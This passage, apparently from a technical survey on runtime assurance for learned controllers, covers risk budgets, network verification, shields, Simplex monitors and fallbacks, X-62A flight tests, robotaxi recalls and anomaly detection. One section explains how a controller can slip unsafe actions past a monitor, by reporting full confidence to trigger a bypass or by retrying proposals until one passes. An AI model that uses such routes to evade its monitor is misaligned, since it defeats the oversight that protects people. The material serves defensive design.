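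Suppose the current risk budget is 5% and an action leads to a corridor with probability 0.9 and to a ledge with probability 0.1. The lowest achievable risk is zero in the corridor and 30% on the ledge. The action's risk is then at least 3%, which is within the budget. The agent can assign the remaining 2 percentage points to the corridor, and because it gets there with probability 0.9, its budget there is about 2.2%. An action with a 20% chance of leading to the ledge would have a risk of at least 6%, so the agent could use it only in a random mixture with safer actions.

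Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses actions based on the current state and budget stays within the limit p, even during learning. The limit covers the whole run, whereas a per-step limit would let risk accumulate over a thousand steps. The method requires a finite number of states and the true transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. If the ledge is icier than the model assumes, the model's 30% figure will be wrong.

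### Verifying the network itself

Neural network verification examines the network inside a policy directly, whereas filters and shields constrain the policy without showing anything about that network. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and a property the outputs should have, and a program either proves that the property holds for every input in the set or finds a counterexample. The leading programs compute lower and upper bounds on the value of each neuron over the whole set. If the bounds are too loose to determine whether the property holds, the programs split the problem into smaller cases and repeat.

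*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program in the main track solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems within their time limits. One long-standing set of problems concerns 45 small networks, each with 5 inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but the properties to be proved concerned only pixel changes to particular images. Proving that a controller is safe is harder, since the property must hold across the whole state space and the proof must account for the system's dynamics. In the competition's set of safety certificates for control tasks, the networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and the tasks had two to six state variables.

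The verifiers make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed program had 94. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so the verifiers' answers can be wrong in cases very close to the limit.

### When the model is wrong

Gaps in the policy's training do not invalidate a filter's proof. If the policy never explored a region during training, or learned it badly, it may propose an absurd action, but the filter will correct it. Yun and colleagues prove their result for any task policy. A change in the environment is more serious, because the filter and the proof rely on the same model.

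On ice, b is 2 m/s² instead of 5, so the vehicle needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. A filter proved safe for the dry road accepts a gap of 12 m at that speed, but on ice the vehicle hits the wall at about 7 m/s even if it brakes fully from that point. The proof is correct, but it assumes more grip than the vehicle has on ice.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines a provable rule for following distance that Intel and Mobileye were using in their test fleet of automated vehicles. The rule assumes a maximum braking rate for the car in front and a minimum for the car behind. The paper lists events that break these assumptions: overheated or wet brakes, a road that suddenly freezes over, a boulder that stops the front car faster than any brake could, and another car that cuts in too close.

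Koopman and colleagues also found a flaw in the rule itself. It compared only where the two cars would stop, but a car with better brakes could sometimes stop behind the other in the calculation even though the two would have collided before then. The arithmetic was right, but the condition did not rule out every crash, so they added a term to correct it.

Measurements can be wrong, just as models can. The filter computes h from the measured gap, and if the camera system misclassifies a white lorry as sky, the filter will allow acceleration toward it. The guarantee therefore covers unexpected observations only when they cause errors in the policy but not in the filter's estimate of the state.

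### Proofs that tolerate an inaccurate model

The oldest approach is to prove safety for a range of conditions. If the engineer assumes only that b is at least 2 m/s², the filter requires a stopping distance of 25 m at 10 m/s on every road. The proof then covers ice patches in any order, however rare or sudden, which no limit on average cost can do. It does not cover smoother ice where b is 1 m/s² and the vehicle needs 50 m to stop.

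A proof that assumes the worst case requires the agent to be cautious everywhere. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second. If the front car can brake at up to 1 g and the car behind can brake at 0.5 g or more, the safe gap is 52 m. If the car behind might manage only 0.05 g, as on ice, the gap is 695 m. Drivers would not accept that gap on a dry summer road. Koopman and colleagues write that choosing a milder "worst case", one that is only probably the worst, "simply buries the problem".

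One proposal is to divide the operational design domain into many small regions, such as flat dry road or steep icy road, each with its own proof and its own gap between model and reality. The remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has identified the right region. This is an improvement because it separates what can be proved mathematically from what sensors must establish. But a vehicle that mistakes ice for wet asphalt can still crash, because it is relying on a valid proof for the wrong region.

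Adaptive shields narrow the range during operation. In another version of the train example by Feng and colleagues, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield starts with cautious bounds on both constants and tightens them as measurements of the train's response come in. For the vehicle, with φ = 0 and a commanded braking rate of 5 m/s², a starting bound of θ ≥ 0.4 requires a gap of 25 m at 10 m/s. The required gap falls to 12.5 m once measurements establish that θ is at least 0.8.

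Because measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The shield adds up these chances and stops updating the bounds when the total reaches a fixed limit, such as one in a million. The agent also must not choose which measurements to use after seeing their values, since it could then keep only the favorable ones.

This approach handles an unfamiliar value of a quantity the engineer named in advance, such as worn brakes or a heavier load, but it handles sudden change poorly. If the unknowns are assumed constant, the bounds only tighten, so a vehicle that has spent ten minutes measuring good grip would enter an icy bend with less protection than it had at the start. Feng and colleagues handle a varying track slope by assuming a maximum rate of change per metre and loosening the bound as the train moves. At the edge of an ice patch, grip would change faster than any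 modest limit of that kind allows.

A more ambitious approach is to learn the dynamics from data and account for the learned model's errors in the safety proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions come with an uncertainty that grows where data are scarce. Before each action, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the agent took the action and a backup controller then took over. Around each predicted state, it draws a region that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. It permits the action only if all these regions are safe and the last one lies inside a known invariant set.

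In an unexplored state, the regions are large, so the check fails and the backup controller acts. The method therefore covers unfamiliar states and errors in the learned equations, but not changes that the state variables don't reveal. For example, a model trained on dry roads would make confident predictions on ice, at least until new data arrived, because the speed and the gap would look normal.

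The theorem also holds only if the engineer supplies the backup controller and its invariant set, the disturbances stay within known bounds, and the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Early in training the estimates were inaccurate, and violations occurred. By the end, the shielded agent was safe in all ten simulated tasks, whereas CPO had violations in eight.

The hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The shield allowed a risk of 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps, so the proven chance of a safe run was at least 90%. In the tests, the robot never fell. But the invariant set was so small that the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot.

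## Safety from a monitor and a fallback controller

Unlike the shield on the one-legged robot, a runtime assurance system should leave the learned policy in control most of the time. Engineers certify the monitor and the fallback controller but not the policy. If both certified parts work, the policy can be a network of any size, and a bad response to an unexpected input does no harm.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) call the aim of this design "separation" in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. The safety argument covers the monitor and the fallback, so developers can retrain or replace the policy without redoing it. This matters for learned policies because new versions appear faster than anyone could recertify the whole system. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose the same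 arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose networks, whose behaviour nobody can specify completely.

Safety filters and shields also override a policy, and Wan and colleagues treat both as special cases of runtime assurance, which is broader because neither the monitor nor the fallback has to come from a mathematical model. The monitor can check limits that engineers found in flight tests, and the fallback can be a human pilot.

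### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues described in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software in a running system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) divides it into a primary controller (here the learned policy), a safety controller, a monitor, and decision logic that selects which command reaches the machine in each control cycle.

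1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to by the next cycle.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, the decision logic passes the policy's action to the motors.
4. If not, the decision logic sends the fallback's action instead.
5. Once the system is well inside the safe region again, the policy regains control.

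The third step requires more than avoiding a violation. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the fallback can keep the system within the limits from that state onward. The recoverable states form an invariant set.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system illustrates the difference. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre: roll the wings level, then pull up. Suppose a jet flies at 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive, so that it loses 100 m of height per second. If the roll takes one second and the pull-up follows a circle with a radius of 1,000 m, the manoeuvre uses

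$$100 + 1000\,(1 - \cos 30^\circ) \approx 234 \text{ m}$$

At 200 m above the ground, the jet has broken no limit, but the fallback can no longer prevent a crash. A monitor that waited for a violation would therefore always act too late. No single height can serve as the trigger either, because the height lost in the recovery manoeuvre depends on the dive. In a 60-degree dive, it is 673 m.

The monitor has to switch even earlier because, as with the train, nothing can correct a bad command until the next cycle. If the monitor runs ten times a second and the policy can drop the nose as fast as the pull-up raises it, the monitor has to switch at about 258 m. Designers commonly shrink the recoverable set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long a cycle lasts.

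*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) emphasises that this approach depends on how well the engineers know the recoverable set. The fallback takes over needlessly if they underestimate the set and too late if they overestimate it. Some engineers work out a simple switching formula in advance, which makes the check fast. Others have the computer verify commands during operation and use a stored safe command if the verification does not finish in time.

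Engineers also disagree about how much proof the fallback needs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes one school that focuses on verifying the fallback, the monitor and the decision logic, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback's safety. PS2-RL is closer to the second, since the computer simulates the learned backup policy's path before relying on it.

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) added a monitor and a fallback controller to RL policies that balance simulated devices: a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The policy chooses an action and how long to hold it. The monitor predicts the device's tilt at the end of that interval. If the tilt would exceed a threshold, a simple linear controller takes over and the monitor checks again after the shortest permitted interval. Haroon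 and colleagues set the threshold below the angle at which the linear controller would need more force than the motors can supply, but for the pendulum the gap is only 1.9 degrees.

The reward penalizes every override, so the policy learns to trigger the fallback rarely. The best policy for the cart triggered it in 0.04% of decisions. A Lagrangian agent trained on the same limit had a violation rate of up to 35%.

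The proof behind the fallback covers only balancing near a known resting position, where a linear approximation of the dynamics is accurate. For a fuller quadrotor model with 12 state variables, the proof's conditions failed a numerical check. In tests, the trained policy flew that model without a single override, but no proof supports this result.

### Bypasses and shared failures

The safety argument can be separate from the policy only if every command the policy sends to the motors goes through the monitor. Wan and colleagues call this the no-bypass rule. If a software fault lets the policy command the motors directly in 1% of cycles, the monitor's guarantee does not cover those cycles.

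Designers can also create a bypass deliberately, for example with a rule that waives the check when the policy reports high confidence. Wan and colleagues show that such a rule removes the guarantee, because a policy that always reports full confidence would skip every check. A network that was not designed to evade the check would also skip it when confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input.

The monitor and the fallback must also run in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three programs share an operating system, the machine loses its protection when an operating system fault crashes the monitor.

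A shared sensor can cause the same loss without a crash. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous error in one situation in 1,000, and the monitor misses one dangerous error in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous error goes uncaught in one situation in a million. If dirt on the lens of a shared camera causes both failures, the rate rises to one in 1,000.

Separate sensors are not enough if the monitor is itself a learned model. Some systems use one network both to choose an action and to evaluate it. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of networks that predict the consequences of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that the shared data and internal representations can make both functions fail together. A monitor trained in the same simulator as the policy also shares that simulator's gaps.

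Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described a more independent check in a recall filing to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). The driving software could lose track of a pedestrian or cyclist close to a slow or stationary car. If the person was there because of a collision, a parallel system would detect the impact and alert remote staff. This system does not depend on the tracking that failed, but it responds only after a collision.

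### Why checking one action at a time can fail

Many monitors test each proposed action and accept a bad one with some small probability, such as 5%. Wan and colleagues show that this error rate does not carry over to the whole system if the policy may try again after a rejection. Suppose every available action is bad and the monitor's errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one of k proposals is

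$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

If a monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each unsafe action, and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. A controller can therefore get an unsafe action past the monitor by proposing different actions until one passes, even if it isn't searching for a weakness.

The risk added by retrying depends on how the monitor's errors overlap. If the monitor makes the same error on every action or on none, retrying adds no risk. If the errors never coincide, each try adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an error, which becomes certain after 20 tries.

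A frozen RL policy that produces one action per cycle does not retry, so this result does not affect the original Simplex design. It matters for controllers that generate many candidate actions and execute the first or best one that passes the monitor, as planners and controllers built on language models commonly do. Adding such a planner to an RL policy to improve performance may weaken a monitor that was adequate before.

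The remedy is to certify a whole set of actions at once, independently of the policy's proposals. The monitor's error rate is then the chance that the set contains any bad action. If it contains none, the policy can retry any number of times, because every action the monitor would let through is safe. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst policy's chance of executing a bad action equals the chance that the set contains one. This holds even for a policy with access to the true state and the monitor's full set, so it also covers a policy that has learned in training where the monitor is weak.

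The monitor maintains a region of states that should contain the true state for the whole run, and it permits only actions that are safe in every state in that region. For example, suppose the vehicle from the previous section is driving at 10 m/s toward a wall. The sensors put the gap between 26 and 30 m, and the road may be dry, with a maximum braking rate of 5 m/s², or icy, with a maximum of 2 m/s². With a 26 m gap, the barrier inequality allows acceleration of up to 3 m/s² on a dry road but requires braking at 1.8 m/s² or harder on ice. The monitor must therefore require that much braking until it can rule out ice.

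If the monitor computes this set without random sampling, Wan and colleagues obtain a simple bound:

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \eta$$

Γ is the chance that the true state ever leaves the region, and η is the chance that the design-time argument about the fallback and the dynamics fails. The policy does not appear in the bound. A poor policy makes the fallback take over more often, which reduces performance.

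A designer can easily underestimate Γ. If the state has 13 variables and the monitor uses a separate 95% interval for each, the chance that all 13 intervals are correct is only about 51% when their errors are independent. The designer has to calculate the confidence for all variables together, over the whole run.

### When two states look the same

The monitor can keep its region small only if its observations distinguish safe states from dangerous ones. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another:

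$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

- α is the chance that the monitor permits the action in the state where it is unsafe.
- β is the chance that the monitor blocks the action in the state where it is safe.
- δ measures how much the observations differ between the two states, from 0 if they are identically distributed to 1 if they never overlap.

Suppose dry asphalt and black ice look identical to the sensors, so δ is 0. Holding speed with a gap of 26 m is acceptable on the dry road but not on the ice. If the monitor permits it on the dry road 99% of the time, it also permits it on ice 99% of the time, because its decision depends only on what it observes. If better sensors raise δ to 0.5, the monitor still permits it on ice at least 49% of the time. For the monitor to wrongly refuse on the dry road and wrongly permit on ice no more than 1% of the time each, δ has to be at least 0.98.

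The limit applies to every monitor, including one that takes more measurements or deliberately probes the road, as long as those measurements do not raise δ. The problem arises in ordinary tasks. In Haider and colleagues' robot arm example, a monitor that reads only the arm's inputs cannot tell the heavy box from the normal one until the arm lifts the box.

A system can still be safe if it doesn't depend on telling the states apart. The developers can exclude one of them in advance, for instance by keeping the vehicles off the road in freezing weather. The monitor can permit only actions that are safe in both states, which here means braking early. If no such action exists, the fallback must take over, and it must also work in both states.

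Wan and colleagues report theorems but no experiments, and they take η as given. In the original Simplex design, which assumes perfect knowledge of the state, η is the only remaining risk, so the strength of the guarantee depends on whether the fallback works.

### The X-62A flights

The US Air Force has tried this arrangement with learned policies in a real fighter jet. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new control software. According to Defense News, it flew 21 test flights with AI agents between December 2022 and September 2023. The agents came from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

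The agents had learned by RL in simulation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* describes "billions" of simulated runs in which agents received rewards for good manoeuvres. Shield AI, one of the developers, writes in *Autonomy for the World* that its agents trained against a league of increasingly capable opponents. The first simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the developers added one before the live flights.

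During the flights, the agents' commands were subject to a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands control to a human safety pilot. The pilots could also disengage the agent themselves.

The school left the safety trips unchanged for what its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called "completely unproven robots". He said every test flight was rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The separation that Wan and colleagues describe seems to have worked in practice. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that engineers could update agents from flight data and fly them again within hours without airworthiness problems. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School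 and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

The campaign began with 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, which DARPA shared with an AFRL programme. All the opponents were simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major issues but "some differences" from the simulations. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks, and the two jets came within about 600 m of each other at speeds of up to 1,900 km/h. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 flights before these dogfights, while Defense News includes the dogfights in the 21.

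The safety pilots never had to take over, and the school's commandant told The Debrief that the agents broke none of the training rules. This shows that engineers can test learned policies in a dangerous task at an acceptable risk, which DARPA's programme manager said was the purpose. It does not establish a low failure rate, because even if all 21 flights had been alike, 21 flights without a takeover would rule out only takeover rates above about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The Air Force and DARPA also declined to say how often the agents won.

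In their accounts of the flights, Edwards Air Force Base, AFRL and DARPA do not report how often a safety trip disengaged an agent, so it is unclear how much the monitor contributed to safety. If no safety trip ever did, the flights are evidence that the agents behaved well, but little evidence of whether the safety trips would have caught one that behaved badly.

In a later and harder test of the monitor on the same aircraft, the X-62A, human pilots flew with a filter based on barrier functions and deliberately tried to break the filter's limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports success on all 14 test points in this September 2024 test. The result is direct evidence about the filter, but an RL agent may find different weaknesses than human pilots look for.

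RL agents find manoeuvres that people don't expect. In about six flights in autumn 2025, agents tried to evade simulated missiles. Aerospace America describes one agent that turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which made the crew float out of their seats. The crew took over whenever an agent exceeded the safety parameters. Monitoring limits on speed or load has a major advantage over monitoring the policy's style, because the limits work the same way for strange manoeuvres as for familiar ones.

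### Stopping as a fallback

A driverless car usually has to stop, which is a worse fallback than a jet has at altitude with a pilot on board. Philip Koopman, whose analysis of braking distances appeared in the previous section, told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program automated vehicles to stop when they are unsure. A stopped car is safe forever in a model where the only harm is a collision with a wall, but on a real road it may block people who need the lane.

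Recent robotaxi incidents test such fallbacks, though not RL. None of the three 2026 recall filings discussed below, which Waymo and Zoox submitted, mentions RL, and the field for the cause of the defect is blank in all three. The incidents are also weak evidence of how often robotaxis crash, which has to be measured over many miles.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, but one car may account for several of these. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. A city supervisor said that videos showed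 fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars.

The cars detected the dark signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and these requests spiked during the blackout.

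Waiting for remote staff to confirm is a reasonable fallback for one car at a broken signal. It fails when hundreds of cars need it at once, because they depend on the same staff and block the same streets. Certifying the fallback for one car at a time would have missed this problem, so the safety argument for a fleet has to account for how many cars could need the fallback at once.

Waymo's flood recall concerns a different kind of fallback failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable but kept driving at reduced speed. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, where crews recovered it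 four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescue from high water in the city on 4 April.

The cars detected the water, but slowing down was too weak a response. Although it reduces the danger from many hazards, deep water can carry away even a slow car. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. This narrows the conditions of use, so the cars are less likely to need a fallback they do not have.

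It is not always clear whether a system failed to notice a problem or failed to respond to it. In May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said this happened because the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The earlier cases in Phoenix were clearer, because the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them.

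For the 3,871 vehicles in that recall, Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, corrected the priorities, and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in such a zone. The problem persisted or returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on 30 November Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The police cases show that judging when to end a stop can be as important as judging when to begin one.

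The incident behind Zoox's smoke recall was mainly a failure of detection. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed. Zoox told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The company found no injuries and no similar events.

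The car stopped only after driving into the place it needed to avoid. The week before the recall, the top US road safety official had described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Zoox updated the software in all 105 of its cars to detect smoke better, but this doesn't help with other hazards that nobody has thought to add to the monitor's checks.

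## Safety from recognising unfamiliar situations

An anomaly detector raises an alarm when the current situation differs too much from a description of normal operation, which engineers build from recordings. Unlike Zoox's check for smoke, it does not require anyone to name the hazard in advance.

Such a detector is useful because every other assurance comes with conditions. A learned limit on crashes holds only for the mix of weather in training, and a proof about braking holds only for the grip that the model assumes. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, point out that assurances about RL agents hold only in situations that closely resemble training. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, add that nobody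 can assume safety guarantees hold outside the operational design domain, and that in a complex environment it is hard to tell when a system has left it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats such departures as inevitable for robots, because nobody can fully control the conditions in which they work.

### What detection adds to other safety measures

A detector acts during operation. It doesn't improve the policy, and it prevents nothing unless something else responds to the alarm. With a detector and a response in place, harm can still occur in three ways, which gives a simple bound:

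$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm in a familiar situation}) + P(\text{unfamiliar, no timely alarm}) + P(\text{timely alarm, response fails})$$

Suppose one episode in 100 is unfamiliar, the detector misses 10% of those, and the response fails after 5% of timely alarms. The last two terms then add up to about 1 in 700. Without the detector, the only safe assumption would be that every unfamiliar episode ends in harm, so the corresponding figure would be 1 in 100.

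The first term has to come from another source, such as testing or a proof, so detection can only supplement the other kinds of guarantee. The 10% is the weakest number in the calculation because it is supposed to cover unforeseen situations, but engineers can measure it only on faults they have thought of.

In the robot arm study, Haider and colleagues propose an order of work for developers:

1. Define the operational design domain.
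2. Work out how unexpected events could show up in the task, for example as odd readings or as odd movements. Listing the events themselves is impossible by definition.
3. Choose a detector that suits those kinds of event.
4. Set the threshold above which the score raises an alarm.
5. Provide a fallback policy that takes over after an alarm.

Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but interrupts the agent more often. Since engineers have no examples of truly unexpected events, they usually set the threshold from normal data. One common choice is the 99th percentile of normal scores, so that one normal step in 100 raises an alarm. Another is the highest score in a set of normal recordings, but that score depends on the amount of data recorded. Haider and colleagues (2023) found that using the highest score worked reasonably well for three simulated tasks with episodes of 150 to 200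 steps. For a running robot with episodes of 1,000 steps, the recordings contained more random peaks, which made the threshold much too high.

The right response depends on the system. A car can slow down or pull over, a drone can hand control to a pilot, and a robot arm can stop moving. Hodge and colleagues add slower responses, such as retraining the policy and revising the safety case. Asking a person for help works well if alarms are rare and independent, which the robotaxis' requests during the San Francisco blackout were not.

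An alarm indicates that the evidence for safety no longer applies, but it doesn't necessarily mean danger. Hodge and colleagues stress that a system can meet an unknown scenario and handle it safely. Whether the system should stop after an alarm depends on the consequences of stopping.

### Rival definitions of an unexpected input

A picture is unfamiliar to an image classifier if it shows something outside the classifier's fixed list of classes. An RL agent has no such list, and there is usually no single correct action to compare its choice with, because many policies can be equally good. Haider and colleagues collected definitions of "unfamiliar" that researchers could use instead. The table applies them to an arm that lifts a box.

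| An input is unexpected if it involves | A change it catches | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| anything not seen in training | all of them | none, but it also rejects nearly every normal reading |
| a single state far from training states | a box near the table's edge | a heavier box in the usual place |
| an odd trajectory | a box that slides away from the gripper | a shaky lift close to the usual path |
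| changed dynamics | a heavier box, once the arm pushes it | a box near the edge that moves as usual |
| changed context | a weight or friction outside the training range | a property that nobody listed, such as liquid sloshing inside |
| changed meaning | a glass jar with the shape and weight of the box | a heavier box, which is still a box |
| a changed task or value | an instruction to throw the box | a drop that barely delays delivery |

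The strictest definition appeals to safety engineers because it permits only situations in which they already know how the agent behaves. But the arm's input is 25 continuous numbers, and the same combination almost never occurs twice. Any usable definition therefore has to allow some generalisation, and the dispute is over how to measure similarity.

Comparing whole trajectories sounds like an improvement on comparing single states, but the simplest method adds up the distance at each step:

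$$d(\tau, \tau') = \sum_t \lVert \tau_t - \tau'_t \rVert$$

Suppose the arm performs a perfect lift 5 cm to the left of a recorded one. Summed over 50 steps, the distance between the two lifts is 250 cm. If the gripper instead shakes by 1 cm around the recorded path, the total is only 50 cm, so the shaky lift counts as more familiar.

Researchers disagree about whether a faulty sensor should count as an unfamiliar situation. Haider and colleagues (2023) counted only severe changes to the transition rule. They argue that a detector need not react to a 1% change in body mass, since such changes barely affected the agents' rewards. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) call changed dynamics "semantic" anomalies and changed observations "sensory" ones, and want detectors to cover both. The wider definition suits safety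 better, because a smudged lens can mislead the policy as badly as a heavy box can, even though it doesn't change the physics.

Defining familiarity by context means describing the environment with a variable c, such as the box's weight, and checking whether c lies in the training range. Adaptive shields do the same with the unknown constants of a train. Both methods require somebody to name the quantity in advance. A change in meaning is probably closest to what people have in mind when they call a situation strange, but Haider and colleagues know of no general way to measure it. Hodge and colleagues describe a "feature gap", in which two objects differ in meaning but share the texture or shape that an algorithm relies on.

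A definition based on value treats two states as similar if they lead to similar future reward. The agent rarely receives a reward signal after deployment, and the definition ignores any harm that the reward omits. In the arm experiment, the average return was −19.4 with the heavy box and −20.2 with the box near the table's edge. The two situations are nearly equivalent by that measure, although the heavy box caused 30 critical drops and the box near the edge caused 12.

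### Distance from normal data

Most of these detectors are trained on recordings of the finished policy rather than on its training history. The training history includes crashes, so a detector trained on it might classify the moments before a crash as familiar. Haider and colleagues recorded 100 normal episodes of the frozen arm policy to train their detector.

The simplest detector stores the normal states and measures the distance to the nearest one:

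$$z_t = \min_i \lVert s_t - s_i \rVert$$

*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) applies this to a real robot that reaches for a door handle. A network converts each picture from the wrist camera into a list of features, and the detector raises an alarm if these are too far from the features of even the closest normal picture. The anomalies it is meant to detect include a covered camera, an object over the handle and an arm that has strayed from its path.

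Plain distance depends on the units. A 10 cm drop adds 0.1 to the distance if the heights are in metres and 10 if they are in centimetres. It also ignores how readings normally vary together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both, using the average μ of the normal data and their covariance matrix Σ:

$$z_t = (x_t - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x_t - \mu)$$

Suppose the heights of the gripper and the box each have a standard deviation of 10 cm and a correlation of 0.9, because the box usually travels in the gripper. If both are 10 cm above their averages, the score is about 1. If the gripper is 10 cm above and the box 10 cm below, the score is 20, although the plain distance from the average is the same. For two normally distributed readings, a threshold of 9.2 gives a 1% false alarm rate, so the detector flags the dropped box but not the ordinary lift.

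In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Sun and colleagues apply the formula to features from the layer just before the policy network's output. They fit a separate average and covariance for each action and use the smallest resulting distance. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the threshold follows from statistical theory. A robust version estimates the average and covariance from the most compact subset of the data, in case some recordings are faulty.

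Hodge and colleagues call a detector that uses the policy network's own features a filter, and a separate model placed around that network a wrapper. A filter takes less computing but shares the policy's weaknesses. If the policy network has discarded the information that would reveal an anomaly, the filter cannot detect it.

The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that normal data form one roughly elliptical cloud. If a robot arm always works on the left or right side of a table, the average position lies in the middle, where the arm never goes, and the detector gives that position the lowest anomaly score. Kernel density estimation, which adds up small bumps centred on each recorded state, avoids this assumption but works poorly when the state has many dimensions.

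### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. If g compresses and h rebuilds, the anomaly score is the squared error:

$$z_t = \lVert x_t - h(g(x_t)) \rVert^2$$

The network has to use regularities in normal data to compress the data well. For example, it might store a single height for both the gripper and the box during a lift. When the box has fallen, one number can no longer describe both heights, so the error rises.

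Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) present *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for RL anomaly detectors, and warn that a flexible autoencoder can reconstruct some abnormal inputs too well. Its reconstruction error is therefore not the probability that something is wrong.

One of their test faults, which delays the observations of a simulated lunar lander by up to ten steps, shows a limit of all these methods when they score one state at a time. Each delayed state is a normal state from earlier in the flight, so neither its distance from normal data nor its reconstruction error gives reason for an alarm.

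### A box that has become heavier

Weight causes the same problem. Suppose the arm's push normally moves the box 2 cm in one time step. The new box has 20 times the mass, so the same push moves it only 0.1 cm, ignoring friction. The gripper touches a stationary box before the push and an almost stationary box 0.1 cm further along after it. Both situations occur in normal episodes, so a detector that compares single frames with recordings gives both frames a score near zero.

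The anomaly is in the combination of state, action and next state. To find it, engineers train a dynamics model on normal transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action. They can turn its predictions into an anomaly score in two ways.

Ensemble disagreement trains M models on different random samples of the data and measures how far their predictions ŝ differ from their mean s̄:

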